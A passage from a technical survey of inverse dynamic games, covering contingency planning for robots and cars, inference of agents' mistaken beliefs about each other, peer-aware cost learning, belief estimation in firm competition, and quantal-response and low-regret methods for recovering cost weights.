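The worst case for the robot is a partner who cares little about the mark, so the worst-case plan has the robot push hardest at first. The average plan lies in between. The branching plan starts almost the same way, but the robot then pushes less if the partner turns out to be helpful and more if not.

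None of these plans is disastrous, because the players can correct a poor first push with the second, but some mistakes on a road can't be corrected. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2024), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, consider a car approaching a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may continue to the right or turn back to the left. The car has to pass behind the pedestrian, so each possibility leaves a different side open. If both are equally likely, committing to one puts the car on a collision course half the time. A single plan that is safe in both cases has to treat both sides as blocked, so the car has to brake hard. An experienced driver would slow a little, wait for the pedestrian's next step, and then go around the open side.

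A contingency game produces this third behavior. The robot plans one trajectory for each candidate θ, and the trajectories must share their actions until a branching time tb, when the robot expects to know which candidate is true:

minimize Σθ b(θ) JR(zθ), subject to identical robot actions for all θ at times t < tb.

Here b(θ) is the probability of candidate θ, JR is the robot's cost, and zθ contains both agents' trajectories if θ is true. Each candidate has its own version of the other agent, which minimizes its cost given the robot's trajectory in that branch. Peters and colleagues solve for all these trajectories together as one equilibrium.

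Setting tb to the first time step removes the shared part, so the robot has to pick a branch immediately, which amounts to committing. Setting it to the last step gives the average plan, which also has to satisfy the safety constraints for every candidate with nonzero probability. A 1 percent chance that the pedestrian turns back therefore blocks one side of the road as completely as a 50 percent chance, and the average plan becomes nearly as cautious as the worst-case one.

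The model assumes that all uncertainty disappears at tb, whatever the robot does, so the plan includes no actions taken to learn. If the robot sets tb too early, it may reach a point where its next move depends on the pedestrian's direction before it has inferred that direction. The robot can revise tb each time it replans, but it can't undo the distance it has already driven. The model also needs a short list of candidates, so Jain and colleagues grouped their 1,000 samples into two clusters to use a contingency planner.

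Le Cleac'h and colleagues use a form of caution that takes less computation and is closer to planning for the worst case. They solve the game at the mean estimate but require the robot to stay out of ellipses drawn around the trajectories that the sigma points predict. In their example, the robot and another driver both approach an obstacle in one lane. At first the ellipses cover the other driver's path whether they pull out or yield, so the robot slows down. As the estimate improves, the ellipses shrink and the robot speeds up. The ellipses add almost no computing time, because the filter has already solved the games.

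Planning for an event that doesn't happen can raise a robot's costs. In the runs where the oncoming car went straight, Jain and colleagues' robot had the lowest costs when it planned with only the most probable goal. The planner that used the whole distribution was occasionally too cautious.

### Catching a target that tries to escape

Some tasks leave no time for elaborate estimates. Chen and colleagues' drone has to descend on a fleeing ground robot and close a four-fingered gripper around it. The drone knows the robot's goal but not its cost weights. It keeps a single estimate of those weights and replans 20 times a second.

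In simulation, this planner caught the target in every run. A planner that expected the target to keep its current velocity succeeded in 58 percent of runs, and a controller that simply steered toward the target's current position never did. The planning horizon had to be long enough for the drone to exploit its predictions:

| Steps planned ahead | Prediction error | Average time to capture |
|---|---|---|
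| 10 | 1.4 mm | no capture |
| 15 | 3.3 mm | no capture |
| 20 | 8.1 mm | 9.6 s |
| 25 | 42.5 mm | 11.3 s |

The shortest horizon gave the most accurate predictions, but they didn't reach far enough into the future to be useful.

In hardware tests, the drone captured the target and delivered it to a set location in all five attempts, and its weight estimates settled within 4 seconds. The conditions were favorable, since the target moved at no more than 0.25 meters per second and a motion capture system supplied positions accurate to less than a millimeter. Chen and colleagues expect difficulty with sudden changes of strategy, and leave estimates that include uncertainty to future work.

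They also assume that the target knows the drone's objective and computes an equilibrium from it. This was true in the experiments because a game planner given the drone's objective steered the target, although the target's wheels didn't follow the plan exactly. Chen and colleagues argue that a less well-informed target would usually be easier to catch. That may hold for a pursuit, but the estimated weights could still be wrong. If the target underestimates the weight the drone places on reaching it, it will flee less, and the drone will underestimate the weight the target places on escaping.

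## When agents misjudge one another

The drone in the last example assumed that its target already knew the drone's objective. Most of the methods so far similarly assume that the agents know one another's costs, though the observer doesn't. Without that knowledge, the agents couldn't compute the equilibrium that the observer fits to their movements. Inference under this assumption is called level-1 inference.

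In the one-push table game, suppose player 1 wrongly believes that player 2 doesn't care about the mark and will do nothing. Player 1 therefore pushes by 0.5. Player 2 knows both players' costs and thinks player 1 does too, so it pushes by 0.2 as before. The table stops at 0.3, which neither player expected. A level-1 observer then calculates

q1/r1 = 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and q2/r2 = 0.2/0.3 = 0.67,

although the true ratios are 1 and 0.5. The residual is zero, and solving the game with the estimated ratios reproduces both pushes and the final position exactly. Nothing in the recording gives the mistake away.

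The fitted model even predicts correctly from other starting points, as long as player 1 keeps its false belief. If the table starts at 3, it stops at 0.9, as the model predicts. The predictions fail once player 1 finds out that player 2 helps. From a start of 1, the table then stops at 0.4, but the model still predicts 0.3.

### Each agent in its own game

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, drop the assumption that agents know one another's costs. Let Wi be all the weights that agent i has in mind, meaning its own true weights and its beliefs about everyone else's. For a given guess at W1, …, WN, the observer predicts the agents' behavior as follows:

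1. For each agent i, compute an open-loop equilibrium of the game in which everyone's weights are as agent i imagines them.
2. Keep agent i's own actions from that equilibrium and discard the actions that agent i imagines for the others.
3. Combine the actions kept from all N games into one joint trajectory.

The observer then looks for the weights and beliefs under which this joint trajectory best explains the observations:

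maximize p(y | x, u) over W1, …, WN, subject to u = (û11, û22, …, ûNN),

where ûii is agent i's own action sequence in the equilibrium of its imagined game.

In the table game, player 1 imagines a ratio of 1 for itself and 0 for player 2, which gives pushes of 0.5 and 0. Player 2 imagines a ratio of 1 for player 1 and 0.5 for itself, which gives pushes of 0.4 and 0.2. Each player makes only its own push, so the pushes are 0.5 and 0.2, as observed.

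Each guess requires solving N games instead of one, but the games are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel. Khan and colleagues improve the guess by gradient descent, using the implicit function theorem to differentiate each agent's own actions with respect to its weights and beliefs.

In the model, an agent can be wrong about other agents' costs, but it always assumes that they are right about its own. Player 2, for instance, never considers that player 1 might expect no help.

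### Nonconvexity and the error of level-1 inference

Khan and colleagues prove that the level-2 problem is nonconvex even in linear-quadratic games with convex costs. Their numerical counterexample uses two guesses with losses of 0.061 and 0.603, where the loss is half the squared error in the predicted actions. If the loss were convex, its value halfway between the guesses would be at most their average, 0.332, but the loss there is 0.404.

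The two guesses differ only in one agent's own costs, so beliefs aren't responsible for the nonconvexity in this example. They can cause it too, however. Suppose the observer of the table game knows that q1/r1 is 1 and wants to find b1, the ratio that player 1 attributes to player 2. Player 1's predicted push is 1/(2 + b1), so the squared error is

(1/(2 + b1) − 0.5)²,

which is 0 at b1 = 0, 0.174 at 10 and 0.207 at 20. The curve flattens because a player who expects a lot of help hardly pushes at all, however much help that is. A gradient search that starts on the flat part will make slow progress.

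To study the error of level-1 inference when beliefs are mismatched, Khan and colleagues write the optimality conditions of a linear-quadratic game as one system of linear equations with matrix M. Let Mi be the matrix of agent i's imagined game, zi that game's solution, and M\* the matrix for everyone's true weights. If the equilibria are unique, the smallest loss that level-1 inference can achieve on noise-free actions is at most

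½ Σi ( σmax(Mi − M\*) ‖zi‖ / σmin(M\*) )²,

where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values. Small misjudgments therefore cause only a small misfit, unless the true game is ill-conditioned.

They also state a lower bound, meant to show that the loss must grow as the agents disagree more. Its proof has a gap because it treats the average of the agents' imagined equilibria as the best that a single set of weights can do. In the table game, the average pushes are 0.45 and 0.1, so by this argument the loss should be at least 0.006. But the ratios 1.67 and 0.67 reproduce both pushes exactly, so the loss is zero, and a perfect level-1 fit does not prove that the agents understand each other.

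In their simulations, two agents with identical costs each believed the other's main weights to be at least ten times their true size, and one of these beliefs became more extreme from run to run. With this disagreement, the level-1 loss rose sharply, while the level-2 loss stayed lower. Level-2 inference is guaranteed to fit at least as well if its search succeeds, because level-1 inference is the special case in which all agents assume the same weights. The game also had only three steps, with two action variables per agent, so the observer had at most six numbers to determine each agent's six unknowns. The lower loss alone therefore doesn't show that the estimated beliefs were right.

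### Two cars in a deadlock

Khan and colleagues also simulated two cars side by side on a road with two 2-meter-wide lanes. Both cars had the same target lane, which one of them already occupied, and they had to stay at least 2 meters apart. The cars replanned every 0.3 seconds but never revised their beliefs about each other's target lane. Over 64 simulations, these beliefs ranged across almost the whole width of the road.

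With correct beliefs, the second car changed lanes safely. With moderate errors, it often still managed to, though sometimes aggressively. Larger errors often led to a deadlock, in which both cars kept driving side by side and neither made room. An observer who saw only the deadlock might conclude that both drivers wanted to stay in their lanes.

They then applied both kinds of inference to a run in which the deadlock eventually resolved. The observer saw positions with 10 centimeters of noise and used the latest 1.5 seconds of data. Every estimate started at the middle of the road. During the deadlock, both methods wrongly placed the cars' targets near the middle. The level-2 method also wrongly concluded that each car believed the other was aiming for the middle, which would have explained the deadlock. Such local solutions are expected because the problem is nonconvex.

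Both methods found the true target lane as the interaction continued. When the second car began to change lanes, the level-2 method also recovered that car's false belief about the first. The method's estimate of the first car's belief moved toward the true value but never reached it, because the belief stopped affecting the motion once the cars had separated.

Level-1 inference therefore identified the goals correctly in the end. But a planner would benefit from detecting the false beliefs during the deadlock, since a turn signal can clear up a misunderstanding but doesn't help if both drivers really want to stay where they are.

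### The price of estimating beliefs

With N agents and K weights per agent, level-1 inference has NK unknowns and level-2 inference has N²K. For five cars with five weights each, the number of unknowns rises from 25 to 125, while the amount of data stays the same.

Many of these unknowns may have no visible effect. Khan and colleagues point out that an observer can improve its estimate of a belief only if a small change in the belief would change the observed behavior.

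Even a belief that affects behavior can be impossible to separate from the agent's own weights. Write ai for the true ratio qi/ri and b2 for the ratio that player 2 attributes to player 1. In the one-push game, the pushes are

a1/(1 + a1 + b1) and a2/(1 + a2 + b2).

A push of 0.5 by player 1 therefore implies only that a1 = 1 + b1. Player 1 may have a ratio of 1 and expect no help, or have a ratio of 2 and believe player 2's ratio is 1. Recordings from other starting points can't distinguish these cases, because every push grows in proportion to the starting distance. Level-1 inference gets a unique answer by relying on the failed assumption that each player's belief matches the other's ratio.

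A second push can resolve the ambiguity. In the open-loop version of the two-push game, player i's first push is 2 + ai + bi times as large as its second. Player 1, who expects no help, plans pushes of 0.6 and 0.2. Their ratio is 3, so a1 + b1 = 1, and the size of the pushes then gives a1 = 1 and b1 = 0. Player 2's ratio is 3.5. The joint method for noisy data, described earlier, assumed that both players had the same ratio and corrected any difference as noise, but here the difference between 3 and 3.5 is evidence of what player 1 believes.

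This works only if both players carry out their plans regardless of what happens. After the first push, the table is at 0.17, not at the 0.4 that player 1 expected. A player who was watching would notice this and start to revise its belief.

### Agents that learn about each other

Agents that revise their beliefs can make the same mistake as the level-1 observer. Suppose the two players repeat the one-push game, always starting from 1, and each initially believes that the other will do nothing. In the first round they push by 0.5 and 0.33, and each sees the other's push. If player 1 assumes that player 2 already knows a1, it infers from the push of 0.33 that a2 is 1. If player 1 realizes that player 2 expected no help, it correctly infers 0.5. Player 2 can make or avoid the same mistake. The table's final positions are:

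| Round | Each assumes the other is informed | Each allows for the other's learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.361 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.400 |

In the middle column, both players overestimate each other after the first round and push too little in the second, then overcorrect by less and less. An outside observer who applied level-1 inference to the first round would get ratios of 3 and 2, but applying it to a round a few rounds later would give nearly the right values. Level-1 inference therefore works better on recordings of agents who have had time to get used to each other.

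Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *PACE*, develop a method for two agents that learn about each other in a linear-quadratic game with no fixed end. The agents see the state but not each other's actions. Each one keeps an estimate of its partner's costs and also tracks what its partner currently believes about its own costs. At every time step, an agent does the following:

1. It acts on the best feedback strategy for its own true costs, given its current estimate of its partner's strategy.
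2. It goes back over its stored recent states and calculates how its partner would have acted at each one, given what the partner believed at the time. It compares the resulting trajectory with the real one and takes a gradient step to improve its estimate of the partner's costs.
3. It calculates the update that its partner is making. It knows its own past actions and how the partner would have predicted them, so it can work out the partner's prediction error.

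If both agents start from the same guesses and know each other's learning rule, their calculations stay in step without any communication. The estimation error then evolves as

error(t+1) = (I − αG) error(t),

where α is the learning rate and G depends on the recent data. The error shrinks if all of G's eigenvalues are positive and α is less than 2 divided by the largest. Soltanian and Zhang conclude that the estimates converge exponentially to the true costs, and the strategies to the feedback equilibrium, if the initial guesses lead to stable behavior, α is small enough and the state keeps varying.

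This guarantee can't hold for every entry of a cost matrix. In the point-mass game from the discussion of solution sets, a weight on the product of position and velocity has no effect on behavior, so no amount of data can reveal it. The proof infers that G's eigenvalues are positive from the state's movement alone, which isn't enough when several weights are unknown. The simulations avoid this problem by estimating only one or two weights per agent, all on squared terms.

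In one simulation, a driver and a machine turned the same steering wheel, and each had one unknown weight. Over 500 runs with random initial guesses, both agents' estimates always reached at least 80 percent of the true values with PACE, which accounts for the other agent's learning. When each agent instead assumed that the other was fully informed, 85 percent of the runs failed to converge, and the system became unstable. Both methods used the same learning rate, and a further test showed that the second method works over a narrower range of rates, so tuning might have made more of its runs converge. The difference was smaller when a simulated person and a robot moved an arm back and forth. All the estimates came within 10 percent of the true values, after 4 to 7 seconds with PACE and 6 to 9 seconds with the other method.

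*Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear games in which the agents also see each other's actions. In one example, a simulated person controls the angle of a lunar lander and knows only the horizontal position of the landing site, while a computer controls the thrust and knows only the vertical position. When each assumed the other knew both coordinates, their estimates overshot and they landed in the wrong place. They landed close to the target when each allowed for the other's learning.

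In the version published in 2026, Soltanian and Zhang prove convergence for games in which an agent's action depends linearly on its unknown parameter, as it can when the parameter is a goal position. The proof requires a small learning rate and sufficiently varied data. If the observations are noisy, a constant learning rate leaves some error. If an agent assumes that its partner is informed, the partner's error affects the agent's estimate, and the proof no longer guarantees convergence, however small the learning rate. The result doesn't cover weights on closeness to other cars, for which the only evidence comes from simulations.

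In the largest of these simulations, two cars crossed an intersection 300 times, with random weights on keeping their distance:

| How the drivers plan | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| They know each other's weights | 0 | 1.50 s |
| Each assumes the other is informed | 13 | 1.59 s |
| Each allows for the other's learning | 4 | 1.60 s |
| The same, with signaling | 0 | 1.50 s |
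| Each prepares for the worst case | 2 | 1.65 s |

Signaling means that each driver adds a term to its own cost,

η × (the other driver's next estimate of my weight − my true weight)²,

and so chooses actions that make its own weight easier to infer. This took about 12 percent more control effort than learning without signaling. Soltanian and Zhang prove that a larger η never makes the other driver's next estimate worse, but the proof looks only one step ahead and doesn't cover safety. The collision counts are small, so the ranking of the safest methods is uncertain.

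All of this requires each agent to know how the other learns and what it believed at the start. In a simulated lane merge, the estimates still converged when agents misjudged each other's initial beliefs by up to 70 percent, but began to diverge with larger errors. Two robots from the same manufacturer could easily share their learning rules and initial beliefs, but a robot that meets an unfamiliar agent would have to guess them. Soltanian and Zhang leave estimating a person's learning rule to future work.

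### A variable that changes only beliefs

Economists have a similar problem when they study competition between firms. Whether a firm opens a store depends on its profits and on what it expects its rival to do, and those expectations may be wrong. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, show how an observer can recover both the profits and the expectations by using a variable that affects the rival's decision but has no direct effect on the firm's own profit. The assumption that such a variable exists is called an exclusion restriction.

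Let v(s) be how much more attractive opening a store is to the firm than not opening one, which the observer infers from how often the firm opens stores, as in Liu and Lin's model. Let B(s) be the probability, in the firm's opinion, that the rival will open one. Leaving out future profits for simplicity,

v(s) = π + B(s)Δ,

where π is the advantage of opening if the rival stays out, and Δ is the change in that advantage if the rival enters. Because of the exclusion restriction, π and Δ don't depend on s, so any change in the firm's behavior as s changes must come from its beliefs.

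If s takes M values, the observer has M equations for M + 2 unknowns. Knowing the firm's beliefs at two values of s fills the gap. Suppose s is the distance to the rival's nearest existing store:

| Distance | Actual probability that the rival opens | v(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 50 km | 0.3 | 0 |

If the firm's beliefs are correct at 5 and 10 kilometers, the first two rows give Δ = −4 and π = 2. The third row then gives B = 0.5, so the firm overestimates its rival's interest in distant markets. An observer who assumed the firm's beliefs were correct everywhere and fitted a straight line to the three rows would estimate Δ as about −2.3 and underestimate the effect of competition.

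The same restriction makes it possible to test whether beliefs are correct without knowing them anywhere. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (2012), a set of slides on an early draft, describes the test. For four values of s, at least three of them different, π and Δ cancel out of the ratio

(v(a) − v(b))/(v(c) − v(d)),

which should equal the same ratio of the rival's actual probabilities if the firm's beliefs are correct. With 5 and 10 kilometers in the numerator and 10 and 50 in the denominator, the first ratio is 2 and the second is 0.67, so the beliefs can't all be correct. But the test can miss some biases. A firm that always halves its rival's true probability would pass, because halving every probability leaves the ratio unchanged.

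*Identification and estimation of dynamic games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2012) applies its method to the locations of chain stores, using the rival's store network from the previous year as the variable. It assumes that this network doesn't directly affect a firm's current profit, and that firms have correct beliefs about markets close to the network but can be wrong about more distant ones. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that the study found significant bias in Burger King's beliefs, and that assuming unbiased beliefs made competition look considerably weaker than it was.

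Both assumptions can be questioned. For example, customers may stay loyal to a chain that was there last year, in which case the old network would affect profits directly. Researchers can ask decision makers what they expect instead of assuming that their beliefs are correct in some markets. This might be easier with drivers in a simulator than with fast-food chains.

The table game has a variable of this kind in the slippery floor under player 2. If everyone knows that only a fraction c of player 2's push reaches the table, player 1 pushes by

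a1/(1 + a1 + c²b1).

The floor affects player 1's push only by changing how much help player 1 expects. When c = 0, player 1 knows that no help can reach the table, so its push of 0.5 implies that a1 = 1, whatever it believes about player 2. On a normal floor, where c = 1, player 1 again pushes by 0.5, so b1 must be 0. Together, the trials show that player 1 cares about the mark as much as before but expects no help from player 2.

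## When agents are noisy or still learning

Agents who judge one another correctly may still deviate from equilibrium. People push a little too hard, react late, or are still learning what works. Most of the methods so far treat such deviations as sensor noise or let them distort the estimated weights. An observer can instead assume something weaker than exact equilibrium, but will then learn less about the weights.

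### Cheaper actions more often

In a quantal response equilibrium, agents choose at random but favor actions with a lower expected cost. In the usual version, the probability of an action is

p(ui) ∝ exp(−β E[Ji(ui, u−i)]),

where the expectation is over the other agents' random actions. As in the Stackelberg games described earlier, β says how consistently an agent picks cheap actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the agents approach a Nash equilibrium. Many papers use the temperature 1/β instead.

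The same formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. In *MPOGames* (2022), each agent minimizes its expected cost minus 1/β times the entropy of its own strategy, so it acts as if it placed some value on being unpredictable.

In the one-push table game, the costs are quadratic, so each player's push has a Gaussian distribution. The means are the exact equilibrium pushes, −0.4 and −0.2, and the variances are 1/(β(qi + ri)). With β = 100, the standard deviations are 0.071 for player 1 and 0.058 for player 2. Player 2's pushes vary less because the same deviation from equilibrium raises its cost more.

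### Fitting weights by likelihood

Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign each player a probability density over whole trajectories ζ:

p(ζ | wi) = exp(−Ji(ζ)) / ∫ exp(−Ji(ζ′)) dζ′

They then look for the weights that make the recordings most likely. For feedback play, they first estimate the other players' rules and build them into the dynamics, which leaves a single-player problem. The likelihood includes an integral over every trajectory the dynamics allow, which is usually impossible to compute, so they replace the cost near each recording with a quadratic approximation.

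At the best-fitting weights, the model's expected feature totals equal the averages in the recordings. The expected costs are therefore also correct, even when computed with the true weights. Inga and colleagues call this property of the costs unbiasedness, but the estimated weights can still be wrong. In a simulated feedback game in which two players tilt a beam to control a rolling ball, one weight was estimated as −0.38 instead of 1, although the predicted states were off by at most 1.3 percent of their peak values.

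The players in these simulations followed exact equilibria and only the measurements were noisy, so the tests don't measure how well the method handles players who choose noisily. With feedback play, the largest error in the states was 2.5 percent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels and 36 percent at 15 decibels.

The density omits β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. This already fixes the scale of the weights, so the observer must not also fix r1 at 1. If the observer fixes both, holds player 2's push at −0.2, and sees player 1 push by exactly 0.4 in every recording, the most likely q1 is 5.8. This predicts an average push of 0.68 instead of 0.4. The estimate is too high because only a large q1 can explain why the pushes vary so little. If the observer estimates both weights and the pushes vary with a standard deviation of 0.071, each weight comes out at about 100, and the ratio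 of q1 to r1 is correct.

### Noisy agents who react to each other

Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, object that the earlier method ignores the coupling between the agents when it computes these densities, and that it needs their feedback rules in advance. In their version, an agent in state x chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp(−Q̄i(x, ui)/γi),

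where Q̄i is the agent's expected cost from then on, given that the others also act randomly, and γi is its temperature. Each agent's strategy depends on everyone else's, so the observer has to solve for all of them together. In linear-quadratic games with Gaussian disturbances, the average action is the ordinary feedback equilibrium, and a matrix formula gives the spread. For other games, Mehr and colleagues repeatedly solve linear-quadratic approximations.

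To fit the weights, they simulate trajectories with the current guess and update one agent at a time:

wi ← wi − η (average features in the recordings − average features in the simulations),

where η is a small step size. If the simulated drivers come closer to other cars than the recorded ones did, the weight on closeness goes up. For a single agent, this update follows the gradient of the likelihood. With several agents, it leaves out how a change in one agent's weights affects the others' behavior, so the algorithm solves the game again after every update.

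They tested the method on 87 real merges at one highway on-ramp in China, using nine features each for the merging car and the car behind it. Over five seconds, it predicted positions better than a method that fits each driver separately. It did about as well as the intelligent driver model, a standard hand-designed car-following model fitted to the same data.

The game was less accurate than the other two models on the average gap between the merging car and the one behind it. That gap was 7.4 meters in the recordings, 8.7 in the game's simulations, and 6.8 and 7.0 with the other two models. The two drivers negotiate this gap, so the game's better position predictions don't prove that it captured their interaction.

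### The noise level and the size of the weights

Noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose a driver goes in 80 percent of encounters at a crossing and waits in the rest. In an exact equilibrium, the driver would have to be indifferent. Under quantal response,

β × (expected cost of waiting − expected cost of going) = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39,

so the frequencies measure how strong the preference is.

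In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use such equations for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. They estimate how often each player takes each action and then find the weights by least squares. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations. The weights are unique exactly when the rank of these equations equals the number of weights. Two drivers with two actions each supply two equations, which can determine at most two weights. When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues compute a set that should contain all the weights consistent with the data.

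They assume that β is known, but for people it isn't. The driver's frequencies fit a cost difference of 1.39 with β = 1 equally as well as 0.139 with β = 10. Since β multiplies the whole cost, behavior depends only on the products of β and the weights, so it can't distinguish a careful driver with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the weights and the temperature together by assuming that the weight vector has a known length. In simulated games with a true temperature of 2 and weights of length 1, their average error was 0.12. A method given the true temperature had an error of 0.14. Assuming a temperature of 1 gave an error of 0.50, and assuming 4 gave 1.04.

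Nearly all of the last two errors come from the scale. Halving the temperature halves every weight, which is an error of 0.5 for a weight vector of length 1, and doubling it gives an error of 1. The relative weights remain almost as accurate. When Virk and colleagues instead assumed a wrong length, the relative weights stayed accurate and the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length. Their method therefore measures the temperature only relative to an assumed length, which the data can't confirm.

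This rarely matters for predicting the same driver under the same conditions, but it does matter for comparing drivers, because larger fitted weights may mean stronger preferences or just steadier choices. It also matters when only one of these two factors changes. If the other drivers behaved as before, a driver's 80 percent chance of going would rise to 94 percent whether the stakes doubled or the driver's consistency did.

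### Assuming only low regret

Quantal response still assumes a particular pattern of mistakes. In the table game, it assumes that players are as likely to push too hard as too gently, so it doesn't fit a player who habitually pushes too little. A weaker assumption is that each player's regret is small, whatever the reason. A noisy player with β = 50 satisfies this assumption on average, since its expected regret in the table game is 1/(2β) = 0.01.

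Take player 1's push of −0.4, with player 2 at −0.2 and r1 = 1. Player 1's actual cost is 0.08(1 + q1). The best alternative would have cost 0.32 q1/(1 + q1), so the regret is

0.08 (q1 − 1)²/(1 + q1).

Equilibrium requires this to be zero, which leaves only q1 = 1. Allowing some regret gives an interval:

| Regret allowed | Values of q1 that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.0025 | 0.77 to 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 to 1.57 |
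| 0.04 | 0.22 to 2.28 |

Allowing even a small regret greatly widens the range of weights that fit, because costs are nearly flat around the best action. With an allowed regret of 0.01, about 6 percent of player 1's cost, the largest q1 that fits is almost three times the smallest. For player 2, with r2 = 2, the same allowance gives q2 from 0.45 to 1.68. If the table starts at 3, the equilibria for these weights put it between 0.88 and 1.68, compared with the true value of 1.2.

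More recordings of the same push don't narrow the interval, but higher stakes might. If the table starts at 3, the players push three times as hard, and the allowed regret is still 0.01, q1 must lie between 0.84 and 1.17. People may tolerate larger mistakes when more is at stake, though. If the allowed regret is a fixed share of the cost, the starting position doesn't affect the interval.

A limit on absolute regret also requires a fixed scale for the weights. Dividing all of a player's weights by ten divides every regret by ten, so without a normalization, small enough weights would bring any behavior within the limit.

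### What a click is worth

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, apply this idea to advertisers who bid for space next to search results. Each advertiser has an unknown value v for a click and keeps changing its bid while it learns. The observer can calculate what would have happened if the advertiser had used a single bid b′ throughout. Let ΔP be the resulting change in the average number of clicks and ΔC the change in the average payment. An advertiser with regret of at most ε must satisfy

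v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every bid b′.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks for $30 more, and a lower one would have lost 10 clicks and saved $20. If the advertiser's regret, ε, is zero, the value of a click, v, is between $2 and $3. If ε can be as high as $5, v is between $1.50 and $3.50. Nekipelov and colleagues use the term "rationalizable set" for all pairs of v and ε that fit the data, and prove that this set is convex. If no v fits at a small ε, the advertiser must have made costly mistakes.

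Sampling error in this set shrinks almost as fast as in an estimate that assumes equilibrium. If clicks and payments change reasonably smoothly with the bid, observing eight times as many auctions roughly halves the error in either case. Collecting more data does not eliminate the range of values at a given ε.

They examined a week of data from nine Bing accounts that changed their bids often. For each listing (an ad and its search term), they chose the value that minimized the advertiser's relative regret. About 30 percent of the listings had almost no regret. In the others, regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Advertisers bid about 60 percent of their estimated value on average.

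The 60 percent figure depends on how they chose the values. Picking the value with the least regret attributes as little of the behavior as possible to mistakes, and the rest to what the advertiser wants. Nobody knew the true values, so the data can't show whether that division is right. The method also assumes that a click was worth the same all week.

### Predicting from regret alone

Waugh and colleagues look for a prediction with no more regret than the observed behavior, whatever the weights are. They start from a correlated equilibrium, in which a signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by deviating under a rule like "take the side street whenever the signal recommends the highway."

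When utilities are linear in the features, the regret for each deviation is a vector of feature changes multiplied by the utility weights. Waugh and colleagues prove that a prediction meets their requirement exactly when each of its regret vectors is a weighted average of the observed ones. The utility weights do not appear in this condition, so finding a prediction is a convex problem.

They tested the method on seven simulated drivers who each chose among four routes home, which gives more than 16,000 possible outcomes. The features were time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000 observations.

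They then changed the game and predicted the new behavior without any further observations. The comparison method was a logistic model that predicts outcomes directly from their utility features. The table gives the log-loss, which is lower when a method assigns more probability to what actually happens:

| Change to the game | Waugh and colleagues | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 3.09 | 4.18 |
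| An eighth driver | 3.48 | 4.06 |
| A fuel shortage | 3.14 | 3.50 |
| Road construction | 2.97 | 3.35 |

Guessing uniformly would score about 6.8, and knowing the true behavior would score about 2.7. The simulated drivers followed an approximate correlated equilibrium, so their regret was low by design. Real commuters may have habits that violate the low-regret assumption.

### Watching agents learn

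When estimating cost weights, an observer who knows how the agents learn can use the mistakes they make while learning. Assuming a known learning process is more specific than assuming low regret, but it doesn't require the agents to be doing well yet.

Suppose the table players repeat the one-push game, always from 1, and begin by not pushing at all. After each round, each player adjusts its push by a small step that would have lowered its cost:

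new ui = ui − α (qi x2 + ri ui)

With α = 0.2, both players push by 0.2 in the second round, and the table stops at 0.6. In the third round, player 1 pushes by 0.28. Player 1's two adjustments give

0.2 = α q1 and 0.08 = 0.6 α q1 − 0.2 α r1,

so α q1 = α r1 = 0.2, and the ratio is 1, as it should be. An observer who took the second round for an equilibrium would get 0.2/0.6, or one third. The learning rate α hides the scale of the weights just as β did, since a fast learner with small weights adjusts like a slow learner with large ones.

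The estimate depends on assuming the right learning rule. If the observer assumes each player best-responds to the other's last push, player 1's pushes of 0.2 and 0.28 imply conflicting ratios of 0.25 and 0.54. That conflict would show that the rule is wrong here, but noise could hide it. Mistaken beliefs about the other player could also produce a similar pattern.

*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) fits a learning model to recordings of many agents. In the model, each agent keeps a running score for every action, updates it with the payoff that action would have given against what the others just did, and usually picks actions with high scores. The observer sees only the actions, but given a guess at the payoffs, the model can compute each agent's scores and the probability of its next action. The method then adjusts the guess by gradient descent to make the recorded actions more likely.

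What the method estimates isn't the agents' private costs. It estimates a shared mechanism, a rule that turns everyone's actions into a payoff for each agent, such as a congestion toll or an online platform's formula for bonuses. A private cost would stay with a driver who moved to another city, but a toll would stay with the road. If drivers also disliked toll roads for reasons of their own, the method would attribute that dislike to the toll. (Paying learning agents, as described earlier, does target their own utilities, and it lets the observer choose what they learn from.)

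An and Du prove that, for any given actions of the other agents, noisy choices of this kind reveal the differences between an agent's payoffs, but not a constant added to all of them. If β is unknown, the differences are known only up to scale. In simulations with 40 to 300 agents, the method recovered these differences accurately, but its predictions of the agents' joint behavior got worse as the number of agents grew. When the method assumed the wrong settings for the learning rule, it poorly predicted how agents would behave if they learned differently. All the agents were simulated and followed a rule of the assumed form, so it is still untested whether people learn similarly enough for the method to work.

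### Preferences or irrationality

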